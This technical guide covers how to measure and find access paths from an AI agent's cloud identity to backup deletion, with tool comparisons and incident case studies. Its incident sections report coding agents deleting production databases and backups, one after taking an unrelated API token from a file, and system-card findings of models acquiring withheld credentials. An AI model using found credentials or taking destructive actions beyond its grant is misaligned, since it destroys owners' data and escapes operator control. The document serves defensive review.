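The chance that a path remains after a clean result depends on both the tool's miss rate and how likely a path was before the search, so it isn't the same as the miss rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 companies have a path from their agent to backup deletion, and all 200 use a tool with a 29% miss rate and no false alarms. The tool finds the path at 71 companies and reports nothing at the other 29 or at the 100 that have no path. Of the 129 companies with a clean result, 29 have a path, or about 22%. With a 12% miss rate, the figure is 12 out of 112, or about 11%.

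The general formula is:

remaining chance = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Here p is the chance that a path exists before the search, m is the miss rate and f is the share of path-free configurations for which the tool raises a false alarm. With no false alarms, the formula gives these results:

| Miss rate | 20% chance of a path before the search | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
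| 12% (PMapper, synthetic cases) | 3% | 11% | 32% |
| 29% (PMapper, Bishop Fox) | 7% | 22% | 54% |
| 56% (PMapper, haitmg.pl) | 12% | 36% | 69% |
| 100% (PMapper, two real cases) | 20% | 50% | 80% |

All four rows use published results for the same tool, so the choice of test matters as much as the arithmetic. In the last row, the search changes nothing because the tool would have reported no path whether or not one existed.

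False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If the tool with the 29% miss rate also raised a false alarm at 30% of the path-free companies, only 70 of those 100 companies would get a clean result. Of the 99 clean results in total, 29 would be missed paths, so the chance that a company with a clean result still has a path would rise from 22% to 29%.

No test measures how likely it is, before the search, that a path to backup deletion exists, so the company has to estimate this. Unit 42 analyzed more than 680,000 identities at 200 organizations and judged 99% of the cloud users, roles and service accounts to be overly permissive. Excess permissions don't always create a path to the backups, but they make a very low estimate hard to justify without other evidence. A separate backup account that trusts only a few roles would support a lower estimate.

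### Why test results may not carry over

In most of the planted paths, one principal gains another's permissions in a single step. SpecterOps describes real AWS paths as combining different kinds of steps. For example, someone changes a function, takes on its role, sends a command to a virtual machine, reads an identifier from Parameter Store and assumes a role in another account. A tool has to recognise every step to report the whole path. If it had a 71% chance of recognising each step, independently of the others, it would find 18% of five-step paths. The actual share could be higher, because role assumption is common and graph tools generally recognise it.

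The calculation above assumes that each company has at most one path, but a large company may have several, and a search finds nothing only if the tool misses all of them. With a 29% miss rate, the tool would miss both of two unrelated paths about 8% of the time. If both paths used the same unfamiliar service, however, it would probably miss both.

The tests of PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining also gave the tools the full configuration, but in a real review some of it may be missing. Hu and Khurshid tested the effect of missing information using the version of TAC that asks customers about their permissions. With full information, TAC missed nothing on the same 500 synthetic cases. The version that asks customers missed 57% when it could ask ten questions and 27% when it could ask 100.

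The miss rate also depends on the agent's work. An agent that deploys applications is likely to hold permissions for functions, stacks and build jobs, so how well the tool handles those services matters most. A high score on paths that involve resetting employees' passwords is little evidence of how well the tool will work for such an agent.

### Planting a path to backup deletion

A company can measure part of its miss rate by planting paths that end at a backup. It needs two sandbox accounts, preferably in a separate AWS organization, with one standing in for production and the other for the backup account. Datadog Security Labs gives the same advice for its environments and warns against deploying them in any account that holds customer data or connects to production. The company puts a vault with a worthless recovery point in the second account and copies the kinds of roles its real agent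 would encounter.

For each planted path, the team also builds a copy with one link missing. The tool passes only if it reports the planted path and does not report the copy. This catches tools that always report a path and tools that never detect a particular step.

| Planted path | Twin without a path |
|---|---|
| The agent's role can change a function whose role can assume a backup role | The backup role doesn't trust the function's role |
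| Three role assumptions lead to a role that can delete recovery points but isn't an administrator | The second role can't assume the third |
| The vault's policy denies deletion, but the last role can remove that policy | The last role can't change or remove the policy |
| One reachable role can remove a governance lock, and another can delete recovery points | The agent can't reach the role that removes the lock |
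| A role's trust policy has a condition that the agent always meets | The condition is one that the agent can never meet |

As in the live test on the disposable vault, a tester should try each planted path to confirm that AWS allows the deletion, and each twin to confirm that AWS blocks it. If a planted path doesn't work, a tool that doesn't report it may be right.

The tester should use the same settings and type of query as in the real review. A ready-made search for administrators isn't enough, because a planted path may not end at an administrator. It is better if the tester doesn't know which configurations contain a path, since someone who knows may keep adjusting the query until the path appears.

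A perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. A tool that misses 26% of paths like the planted ones would still find all ten in a ten-path test about one time in twenty. In a 30-path test, a tool that misses about 10% would get a perfect score about as often. These figures apply only to paths like the planted ones, so the team should add new cases when the agent gets a new tool or the company starts using another AWS service.

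## Documented coverage: what current tools model

A tool's documentation can show that the tool will miss some test paths before anyone spends time planting them. For example, a tool that doesn't collect backup vaults can't report a path that ends at one. Documentation is good evidence of such gaps, because a vendor has little reason to leave a supported service off its list. It is weaker evidence of how well the tool handles listed services, so it can't replace a measured miss rate.

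The reviewer needs to find out whether a tool follows chains of identities, whether it covers backup services and the identities that agents use, and how old its data can be.

### Backup services in BloodHound

BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial edition, gained AWS support in July 2026. According to SpecterOps, the first release covered identities and permissions (IAM), the account hierarchy (Organizations), role assumption and federation (STS), storage buckets (S3), encryption keys (KMS), functions (Lambda), virtual machines (EC2), deployment stacks (CloudFormation), Kubernetes clusters (EKS) and Systems Manager, which includes Parameter Store. SpecterOps chose the services where it most often sees attackers gain privileges or move between identities. AWS Backup isn't on the list. Planned additions include RDS, the AI service Bedrock and the container store ECR.

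SpecterOps' *Defend AWS Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) names the same services but ends its list with "and more", so a buyer would need to ask what that includes. SpecterOps' later *Release Summary* (2026) describes new data collection for GitHub, Okta and Active Directory up to mid-November, but none for AWS Backup or RDS. AWS support started as a beta, which can change without an entry in the release notes. The quickest check is to search the graph for a backup vault that the buyer knows it has.

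According to SpecterOps (2026), the GitHub collector has shown since September 2026 which self-hosted runners (machines a company provides for GitHub jobs) a workflow can use and where someone could intercept a job. If a coding agent can run code on such a machine, it may be able to take the credentials of a later job that maintains the backups.

BloodHound doesn't include the vault, so a reviewer can either add it through OpenGraph, as in the worked analysis, or search for roles, which BloodHound does include. For the second method, the reviewer reads the policies in the backup account, lists every role that can perform an action in the target set, and searches for a path from the agent to each one. The list has to be complete, and someone has to update it whenever a role's permissions change.

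The free collector, AWSHound, has other gaps that affect agents. It doesn't yet cover CodeBuild, AWS's build service, although SpecterOps lists it as a priority. The graph therefore doesn't show when an agent can use a powerful role by changing a build job that runs under it. AWSHound also doesn't collect assignments from IAM Identity Center, which many companies use to give employees access to AWS accounts. If an agent borrows Maria's permissions, the reviewer has to look up her assignments by hand.

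### What the bucket and key data can answer

Some backups, such as database exports, are files in an S3 bucket, and BloodHound can search for paths to that bucket. SpecterOps's list of questions for the commercial edition includes who can overwrite a bucket, directly or through a chain of roles. AWSHound has separate edges for reading a bucket, writing to it, having full access to it and replacing its policy. An agent that can replace the policy could remove a rule that denies deletion.

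AWSHound does not collect S3 data by default because doing so is usually slow. A reviewer who keeps the default settings will find no path to any bucket. With S3 turned on, AWSHound records at most 1,000 objects per bucket, so the search should target the bucket rather than a particular object.

The bucket settings SpecterOps lists include policies and public-access settings, but not Object Lock, versioning or lifecycle rules. A reported path to a bucket may therefore be a false alarm if a lock protects the files. The reviewer has to check separately who can edit lifecycle rules.

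BloodHound can show who can decrypt data with a key or gain the ability to do so, but a company worried about losing its backups needs to know who can disable or delete the key. The edges for keys that SpecterOps highlights in AWSHound cover decryption, changes to the key's policy, and grants, which give access to a key outside its policy. The policy edge is the most useful of these, but a principal might be able to disable the key without being able to change its policy. The reviewer should check AWSHound's full list of edges for permission to disable keys and, if it isn't there, read the policies.

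### Agents' identities and their blueprints

An agent in AWS usually works under an ordinary role, which BloodHound includes like any other. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a separate kind of identity for agents. BloodHound Enterprise has an extension for these identities. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) described it as a preview.

Shamir (2026) explains in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that each agent identity is also a service principal. It can therefore hold Azure roles, including roles on backup vaults. Agent identities derive from blueprints, and one blueprint can have many identities. Security researchers have shown that someone who compromises a blueprint could sign in as its identities.

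Suppose a company uses the same blueprint for a coding agent, which has no access to backups, and a restore-testing agent, which can manage the backup vault. If the coding agent can read the blueprint's credentials, it can sign in as the restore-testing agent and delete backups. A review of the coding agent's own roles would not reveal this path. BloodHound can show it because the extension records who owns and administers each blueprint, which agent identities belong to it and what those identities can reach in Azure. The company can close the path by giving agents with access to backups their own blueprint, which other agents can't read or change.

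Agents can also share an identity. In Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, an agent may use its project's identity. If an administrator gives that identity access to a vault for one agent's work, other agents that use the identity get the same access. The extension covers Foundry projects and roles assigned at account level. At launch, support for Foundry agents, their identities and roles assigned at project level was still under development. Because the agent may be missing from the graph, the reviewer should find out which identity the project uses and start a search from there.

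An agent built in Microsoft Copilot Studio may use the credentials of the employee who made it. Anyone who can use the agent can act through it with some of that employee's access. If the maker is a backup administrator, another agent that can call this one might reach the vault without any Azure permissions of its own. BloodHound draws an edge from the Copilot agent to its maker only after confirming that the agent doesn't act as the user who calls it.

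The extension leaves out relationships that SpecterOps can't yet collect reliably, such as who shares a connection to another service. This avoids false alarms, but it makes a clean result less reliable. SpecterOps made the opposite choice for AWS policy conditions.

### IAM Access Analyzer and its six resource types

In June 2025, AWS added internal access findings to IAM Access Analyzer (AWS, 2025). The user selects important resources, and the analyzer reports which users and roles in the organization can access them. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analyzer combines identity policies, resource policies, permissions boundaries and the organization's service and resource control policies.

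These findings cover only six types of resource, which AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists:

- S3 buckets
- S3 directory buckets, a faster kind of bucket
- RDS database snapshots
- RDS cluster snapshots
- DynamoDB tables
- DynamoDB streams, which record changes to a table

According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, the analyzer's check for internal access doesn't cover backup vaults, encryption keys or disk snapshots. A separate check for access from outside covers the keys and snapshots.

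The RDS coverage helps show which roles could try to delete a snapshot through RDS, which is one of the open questions in the target set. It doesn't show who could delete the same backup through AWS Backup, where the permission applies to a recovery point. It also doesn't show who could set the retention of automated backups to zero, because that permission applies to the database, and databases aren't among the six types.

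An AWS internal analyzer can cover a single account or the whole organization, but one limited to a single account considers only that account's users and roles. If a bucket in the backup account lets a production role delete files, an analyzer limited to the backup account won't report that role. To find such roles, a company needs an organization-wide analyzer, which it sets up from the management account. According to AWS's *InternalAccessDetails*, only the organization-wide scope considers service and resource control policies when determining which actions a principal can perform.

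The analyzer can't produce internal access findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles combined. It also reports an error instead of normal findings if more than 3,000 principals have access to one resource. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* describes further errors that affect a single principal, so a resource can have normal findings for some roles and an error for the agent's role. The reviewer has to check for errors before treating a missing finding as evidence that the agent lacks access. A script that uses the older API request for findings can also return a misleadingly empty list, because only the newer one, ListFindingsV2, includes internal access findings.

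### Does the analyzer follow chains of roles?

AWS's documents indicate that IAM Access Analyzer doesn't follow chains of roles, although AWS never says so outright. AWS's explanation of complex access paths mentions only combinations of identity policies and resource policies, though the phrase "access path" in *IAM Access Analyzer findings* could suggest a chain of roles. Each finding has a field for one principal and none for a role in between. For S3 buckets, a finding can also name the source of the access. AWS's *FindingSource* lists a policy, an access control list or an access point as possible sources, but not role assumption.

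A company can test whether an analyzer follows chains of roles. It creates two roles and a bucket, lets the first role assume the second, and gives only the second permission to delete files in the bucket. If the analyzer lists only the second role as able to delete the files, it doesn't follow chains.

Suppose role C in the opening example can also delete database exports from a bucket. The analyzer should report C, but it gives no hint that the agent can become C through B. The reviewer can fill this gap with a graph tool. If R is the set of principals that the agent can act as, and D is the set of principals that the analyzer reports as able to delete the files, then:

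the agent can delete the files ⇔ R ∩ D is not empty

Here R is {A, B, C} and D is {C}, so the agent can delete the exports. The rule is reliable only if both sets are complete. Its advantage is that AWS's software handles the last step, including the bucket's policy, so the graph tool only has to find the chain of identities.

The analyzer's older check for external access can help with the other end of the chain. It reports roles that can be accessed from outside a "zone of trust", the account or organization whose members the analyzer treats as trusted. If the company sets up an external access analyzer with only the backup account as its zone of trust, it reports every role in that account whose trust policy admits production or an outside identity provider. In the worked analysis, it should have reported both B, which trusted the production account, and G, which trusted GitHub workflows.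 If the zone of trust is the whole organization, production counts as trusted and B produces no finding.

AWS doesn't charge for external findings, so this is a cheap way to list the points of outside access to a backup account. However, the finding for role B would name only the production account. The analyzer doesn't check the roles in an outside account, so the reviewer still has to find out which of them can assume B.

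### Blocking a policy before it takes effect

The same tool can check a policy before the company deploys it. The company submits the policy with a list of forbidden actions, resources or both. In AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* (2025), "PASS" means that the policy allows none of the listed access, and "FAIL" means that it might allow some. The check accepts identity policies and resource policies, including trust policies. It uses Zelkova, the solver described in the theory section. If Zelkova can't determine whether the policy allows the access, the check returns "FAIL", which is the safer outcome.

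AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to build this kind of check into a deployment pipeline. In the example, the company has listed permission to delete a DynamoDB table as sensitive. A developer proposes a policy that allows every DynamoDB action beginning with "Delete". The check fails because the wildcard covers table deletion, even though that action isn't written out in full in the policy. The pipeline then posts the failure as a comment on the proposed change. To block the change as well as warn about it, a company also has to require a passing check before the change can be accepted.

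For backups, the forbidden list would contain the actions in the target set. The backup team's roles need permission to perform those actions, so the company should check those roles against a separate list.

A second kind of check compares a new policy with a reference policy and fails if the new one allows anything the reference doesn't. AWS's example uses this check to stop developers from passing sensitive roles to a service. It would also suit the agent's role, because it catches both new delete permissions and new ways to take on other identities.

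Neither check searches for paths. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* states that they consider only the policies submitted to them. A policy that lets the agent assume another role would pass a check for backup deletion, even if that role can delete backups. The pipeline also checks only changes made through it, so an administrator who edits a role in the AWS console bypasses the check. The agent must not be able to change the forbidden list, the reference policy or the pipeline itself. In AWS's example, the list and the reference policy are files in a bucket, so an agent that can write to that bucket could weaken the check.

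### AzureHound and Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer

AzureHound collects data from Entra and Azure for BloodHound, which can then search for chains of identities as it does in AWS. Since March 2026, AzureHound has also collected federated identity credentials, which let an outside identity sign in as an Azure application or managed identity. According to SpecterOps, the GitHub collector has an edge from a repository to the Azure identity it can assume, so the two collectors together can reveal a path from a coding agent's repository into Azure.

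The 2026 release notes do not list Azure backup vaults as an addition to AzureHound, so the reviewer should treat vaults as missing from the graph unless a known one appears there. Even if the vault is missing, a path to the owner of its subscription (the Azure container that holds it) is a warning, because Azure roles apply to everything within their scope. A role assigned only on the vault is easier to miss, so the reviewer should list the vault's role assignments in Azure and search the graph for paths to each principal that has one.

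An outdated collector could also cause a missed path. BloodHound Enterprise will soon stop correcting differences in how collectors write identifiers. SpecterOps warns that AzureHound versions before 3.1.0 can then create duplicate nodes. If the arrow into an identity is attached to one copy and the arrow out to the other, the search will miss the path through that identity.

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer answers queries about access, such as which principals have a certain permission in a project. The reviewer can query the permission to delete backups without waiting for Google to add a node type for vaults. By default, the tool reports access that allow policies grant directly. To include principals that could get the access by impersonating a service account, the reviewer needs to turn on an optional setting. Agents in Google Cloud usually run as service accounts and appear in the results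 under those accounts.

Policy Analyzer doesn't account for deny policies, which can cause false alarms but not missed paths. The larger risk is that it misses a path that doesn't use impersonation, such as changing code that already runs as another service account. Before relying on an empty result, a company should create one test path of that kind and one that passes through two service accounts, and check that the tool finds both. Policy changes usually appear in the tool within minutes, but Google doesn't guarantee this.

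### How a clean result ages

Every search uses the configuration as it was when the tool last read it. AWSHound's data stays the same until someone runs AWSHound again. IAM Access Analyzer repeats its internal analysis daily, so a change made just after one analysis can go unreported for almost a day.

External findings usually update faster, about 30 minutes after someone changes a resource's policy, according to AWS. A change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new analysis, so the finding can be out of date for up to 24 hours. The same can happen if notice of a change doesn't reach the analyzer. An administrator who has just closed a path can request a new scan of the resource instead of waiting.

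Short-lived paths are the hardest to catch. Suppose an administrator gives the agent's role extra permissions at nine in the morning to fix an urgent problem and removes them at eleven. A scan that runs every night never sees them, although deleting a backup takes only one request. If a path stays open for d hours and the tool scans every T hours, with d no greater than T, then for a path that opens at a random time:

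chance that a scan sees the path = d / T

If a path is open for two hours and the tool scans once a day, the chance that a scan happens while the path is open is 2/24, or about 8%. An hourly scan would read the configuration at least once during that time. The tool could then report the path, but perhaps only after the agent had used it.

A clean result can become wrong without any change in the backup account. If role B's trust policy names the whole production account, as it first did in the worked analysis, a production administrator can open the path later by creating a role with permission to assume B. The external analyzer described above wouldn't report anything new, because it has already reported that B trusts production and it doesn't analyze production's roles. Someone who monitors only the backup account for changes would miss the new path too.

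The company can avoid this by naming individual roles in the trust policies of the backup account, as the administrators eventually did for B.

The reviewer should run the search on the day the agent goes live, after the last change to its permissions, and at least daily while the agent keeps its access. Some changes call for a new search before they take effect, or immediately afterwards if the tool can't analyze a proposed configuration:

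- The agent gets a new tool, credential or repository.
- Someone changes a policy, a permissions boundary or a trust policy on a role in R, or on any role that can delete backups.
- Someone creates a role in an account that the backup account trusts as a whole.
- An administrator adds a federated link or relaxes the protection of a branch that can assume a cloud role.
- The company adds an account or starts using another cloud service.

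A new version of the tool is also a reason to search again, even if the company's configuration hasn't changed, because it may detect steps the old version missed. BloodHound Enterprise now shows how long ago it last ran its analysis. The reviewer should also check the date of the last data collection, since a recent analysis may have used old data.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Follows chains? | Covers backups? | Covers agents' identities? | How old can the data be? |
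|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodHound Enterprise for AWS | Yes | Buckets and keys, but AWS Backup isn't listed and RDS is only planned | As ordinary AWS roles; Bedrock is planned | As old as the last collection |
| AWSHound | Yes | Keys, and buckets if the user turns on S3; no vaults | As ordinary AWS roles | As old as the last run |
| PMapper | Yes, between users and roles | Accepts any action in a query, but doesn't read vault policies | As ordinary AWS roles | As old as the last run |
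| BloodHound Enterprise for Entra agents | Yes | Only what the Azure graph contains | Agent identities and blueprints; Foundry coverage is partial | As old as the last collection |
| AzureHound | Yes, through BloodHound | No backup vaults in the 2026 release notes | Service principals; the Entra extension adds blueprints | As old as the last collection |
| IAM Access Analyzer, internal access | Apparently not | Buckets, RDS snapshots and DynamoDB tables; no vaults | As ordinary AWS roles | About a day |
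| IAM Access Analyzer, external access | No | Also keys and disk snapshots; no vaults | Only as part of an outside account or identity provider | Usually 30 minutes, sometimes 24 hours |
| Custom policy checks | No | Any action the company puts on its list | Any policy the company submits | Checks the policy before use |
| Google Cloud Policy Analyzer | Service account impersonation, as an option | Any permission the user enters | As service accounts | Usually minutes, without a guarantee |

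## Incident reports: how agents and intruders reached backups

In February and April 2026, AI agents deleted the databases of two small organizations together with their backups. Neither agent had to take on another role. In two breaches that Microsoft and Google described, human intruders went through longer chains of identities. For each case, we can work out what input a path search would have needed to find the route in advance. In the two agent cases, a good list of credentials and dangerous actions would have mattered more than the search.

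### PocketOS: a token made for another job

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the version of the service used for testing. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume (the storage that holds a database) that contained production data.

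The agent sent the request using an API token, a secret that gives a program access to a service. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. One request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. In the account he posted on Saturday, April 25, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he later calls the day a Friday. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives April 24, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that the deletion happened on April 25.

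Neither Crane nor Railway lists the credentials that PocketOS had given the agent. Since the agent went looking for a token, those credentials presumably couldn't delete the volume. A search that started from them would have come back clean, and it would have been right about them. If reach(X) is every action that someone with the credentials X could perform, directly or through other identities, then:

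reach(granted credentials) ∩ target set = ∅

reach(granted credentials ∪ {domain token}) ∩ target set = {delete the volume}

The symbol ∅ means the empty set. The two lines differ only in the token, which a scan of the files on the agent's machine could have found.

A reviewer who found the token would have had to check what it could do, not just record it as a token for managing domains. Crane writes that PocketOS had no idea the token could do more, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it.

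The target set also needed to include "delete a volume", even though that name doesn't mention backups. According to Crane, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, which keep backups for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. Using all three would have given PocketOS more backups, but the same request would have deleted them.

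If the reviewer had known about the token, its real permissions and this target, they could have found the problem without a graph. PMapper reads only AWS, and BloodHound would probably have needed someone to add the Railway data by hand. A written list of tokens and what each one can do would have been quicker.

### Whether a narrower token would have helped

Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited further to one environment, such as staging, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

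The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wanted tokens limited to certain operations, while the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by where they apply, such as staging or production. Using a staging token should have protected production. But if the domains belonged to production, PocketOS would have needed a production token to manage them, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that this token couldn't have deleted the production volume. Railway could grant narrower permissions, but only through a system designed for outside applications that act for a user.

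The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either account. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It wrote that answer after the event, and the answer may not describe what led to the request. Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the request, so its content isn't in dispute.

### How PocketOS got its data back

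More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

On Sunday, April 26, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with him. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. It shows the announcement with Monday's date, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. Anyone who relied only on Crane's first post would record three months of data as lost.

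According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. According to a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the recovery came from a snapshot that Railway keeps for deletions at the infrastructure level. The customer who started the thread had deleted data inside a database and wanted the same help, but the person who replied called this a very different situation.

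PocketOS therefore had a backup that its token couldn't destroy, but it didn't know about the backup and couldn't restore it without Railway. A company shouldn't count such copies as isolated backups unless the provider promises to restore from them and specifies which kinds of deletion they cover.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, including deletions of backups. Its dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. An agent with a similar token could still request a deletion, but the company would have two days to notice and undo it. On any platform with such a delay, the reviewer should check whether the same token can shorten it.

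### Models that use credentials they find

AI developers have recorded similar behavior in their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended but offered an improper shortcut, such as an accessible credential. The model was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take these shortcuts, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as also reporting "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when its staff tried the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes early versions that obtained credentials Anthropic had deliberately withheld.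 In *OpenAI's New AI Deleted the Evidence of Its Own Hacking*, Moth says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model used a leaked credential it found during a security test. Newer models may do this less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to gain excessive access or cause data loss.

Models have also used credentials they found on real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used credentials exposed on the internet to enter other companies' services. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. SecurityWeek reports that in one of them, an early version of Opus 4.6 used a password stored on the system. These incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, so they don't show how often a coding agent would do the same during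 ordinary work.

A credential belongs in the start set even if the agent using it behaves better on average. In Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions, including deleting data volumes. Two months after Anthropic published that result, an agent running Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's volume.

### DataTalks.Club: permissions the agent already had

Fortune (2026) reported in March that an AI agent had deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills. The deletion happened on February 26, according to the timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published as alexeyondata.

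Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had put the website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

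Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup by having Terraform delete everything it managed. Grigorev let it continue because he thought this covered only the duplicates. But the old file listed the whole course platform, so Terraform deleted the production database, the network and the servers.

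The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automated snapshots disappeared with it. To get a quick answer from AWS, Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS costs. Support told him that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too, but then found one that he couldn't see in his own console. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. As in the PocketOS incident, the data survived in a copy that the customer hadn't known about.

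The agent used access already set up for its work, so there was no other identity for a path search to find. A direct check of those credentials would have shown that they could delete the database and its backups. Deleting an RDS database can delete its automated backups in the same request, so a company that relies on those backups should include permission to delete databases in the check's targets.

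Learning that the credentials could delete the backups might not have changed anything. Terraform needs permission to delete resources, and Grigorev wanted the agent to delete some that evening. The check would have helped only if it had led him to put the backups, or all of production, out of reach of those credentials.

Some of his later changes do more to prevent another accident than to isolate the backups:

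- **Manual control:** the agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reviews each plan and runs it himself.
- **Deletion protection:** he turned this on in both Terraform and AWS, but points out that someone can turn it off again. Like a removable vault lock, it adds a step to the path.
- **Backups outside Terraform:** a similar Terraform command would leave these alone, but credentials with permission to delete them directly could still do so.
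- **A nightly restore:** an automated job creates a database from the latest backup and checks that it can be read. This shows that the backup works, not that it is isolated.

Separate AWS accounts would provide more isolation, and Grigorev is considering them for the new website's development and production environments. Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, explains why access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

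Most of the details come from Grigorev alone. He calls the incident his own fault, so he had little reason to exaggerate his part in it.

### Storm-0501: from an office network to Azure backups

Microsoft (2025) describes an attack in which the intruders needed a much longer route to the backups. An extortion group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 deleted data and backups from a large company's Azure subscriptions and then demanded a ransom.

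The company had several subsidiaries with their own Active Directory domains and separate Entra tenants, which are the directories that hold an organization's cloud identities. Microsoft's report begins after the intruders had gained administrator rights in one domain. They took over a server that copies identities from Active Directory to Entra and used its account to map one tenant with AzureHound, which defenders also use. They then tried to sign in as several privileged users, but the company's sign-in rules and second-factor checks stopped them.

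The intruders moved to another synchronization server, which served a different tenant, and mapped that tenant too. There they found a non-human account that held Entra's Global Administrator role and had no second factor registered. The account also existed in Active Directory, so the intruders could reset its password there, and the synchronization server copied the new password to the cloud. They registered their own second factor and found a server that met the company's device requirement.

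A Global Administrator account can grant itself access to Azure resources. The intruders did this and made themselves owners of all the available subscriptions. They deleted disk snapshots, restore points, storage accounts and groups of backed-up resources in Recovery Services vaults.

Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some deletions. The intruders removed several of these protections, but some of the immutability policies held. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but administrators may have locked those policies permanently. The intruders then encrypted the remaining storage with a new key and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default and the owner can recover them, which limited the damage.

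A path search could have shown much of this route in advance. It would have needed data from Active Directory, Entra and Azure combined in one graph, including the links that synchronization creates between accounts. A list of Azure role assignments alone might not have included the key account, because its Entra role let it grant itself Azure access later.

The sign-in rules make the search harder because the intruders found ways to meet them. A tool that treated the account as blocked by these rules would have missed the path. The reviewer needs to know which privileged accounts have no second factor registered. It is also safer to assume that an intruder who controls the network may be able to meet a device requirement.

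Microsoft recommends that Global Administrators use cloud-only accounts, whose passwords the intruders could not have changed through Active Directory. It also recommends that every privileged user have a second factor registered in advance, which would have stopped the intruders from registering their own. Microsoft has since restricted what the synchronization accounts can do.

A coding agent wouldn't normally start with administrator rights over a company's network, so this case provides little evidence of how likely an agent is to follow such a route. But automation accounts belong in the graph, because the key account in this case, which no person used, led to every Azure subscription in the tenant.

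### From GitHub to an AWS administrator role

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach that started on a developer's computer, where a coding agent might also start. In August 2025, someone added malicious code to Nx, a popular package for developers. An employee's code editor ran the code when a plug-in updated. The code stole the employee's GitHub token and tried to use an AI tool on the computer to look for configuration files.

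Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub environment and obtained the credentials of a service account. A federated link let that account take on an AWS production role meant for CloudFormation deployments. The role had permission to deploy a stack that created another role, so the intruders created one with administrator rights. They went from the stolen token to full control of the AWS environment in less than 72 hours:

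GitHub token → GitHub service account → deployment role → new administrator role

The intruders read files in S3 buckets and destroyed virtual machines and databases in production. Google doesn't report that they deleted backups. But an administrator in a production account can normally delete the backups there unless a permanent lock or an organization-wide policy prevents it.

A search limited to AWS could have found the last step if the tool accounted for a stack's ability to create roles. It could not have connected the deployment role to an employee's token, because the graph would also need to include what the token can do in GitHub, which service account credentials someone could obtain there, and which cloud roles accept those credentials. An agent using that token would have started from the same point, even if the company had given the agent no AWS permissions.

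Google recommends that deployment roles have no permission to create roles. If a role only needs to update existing infrastructure, Google also advises letting it update stacks but not create them. This would have blocked the step the intruders used, but it can still allow the stack-update path that all four tools missed in Bishop Fox's test. A company that follows the advice should check which roles its existing stacks use.

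### How far four cases can be trusted

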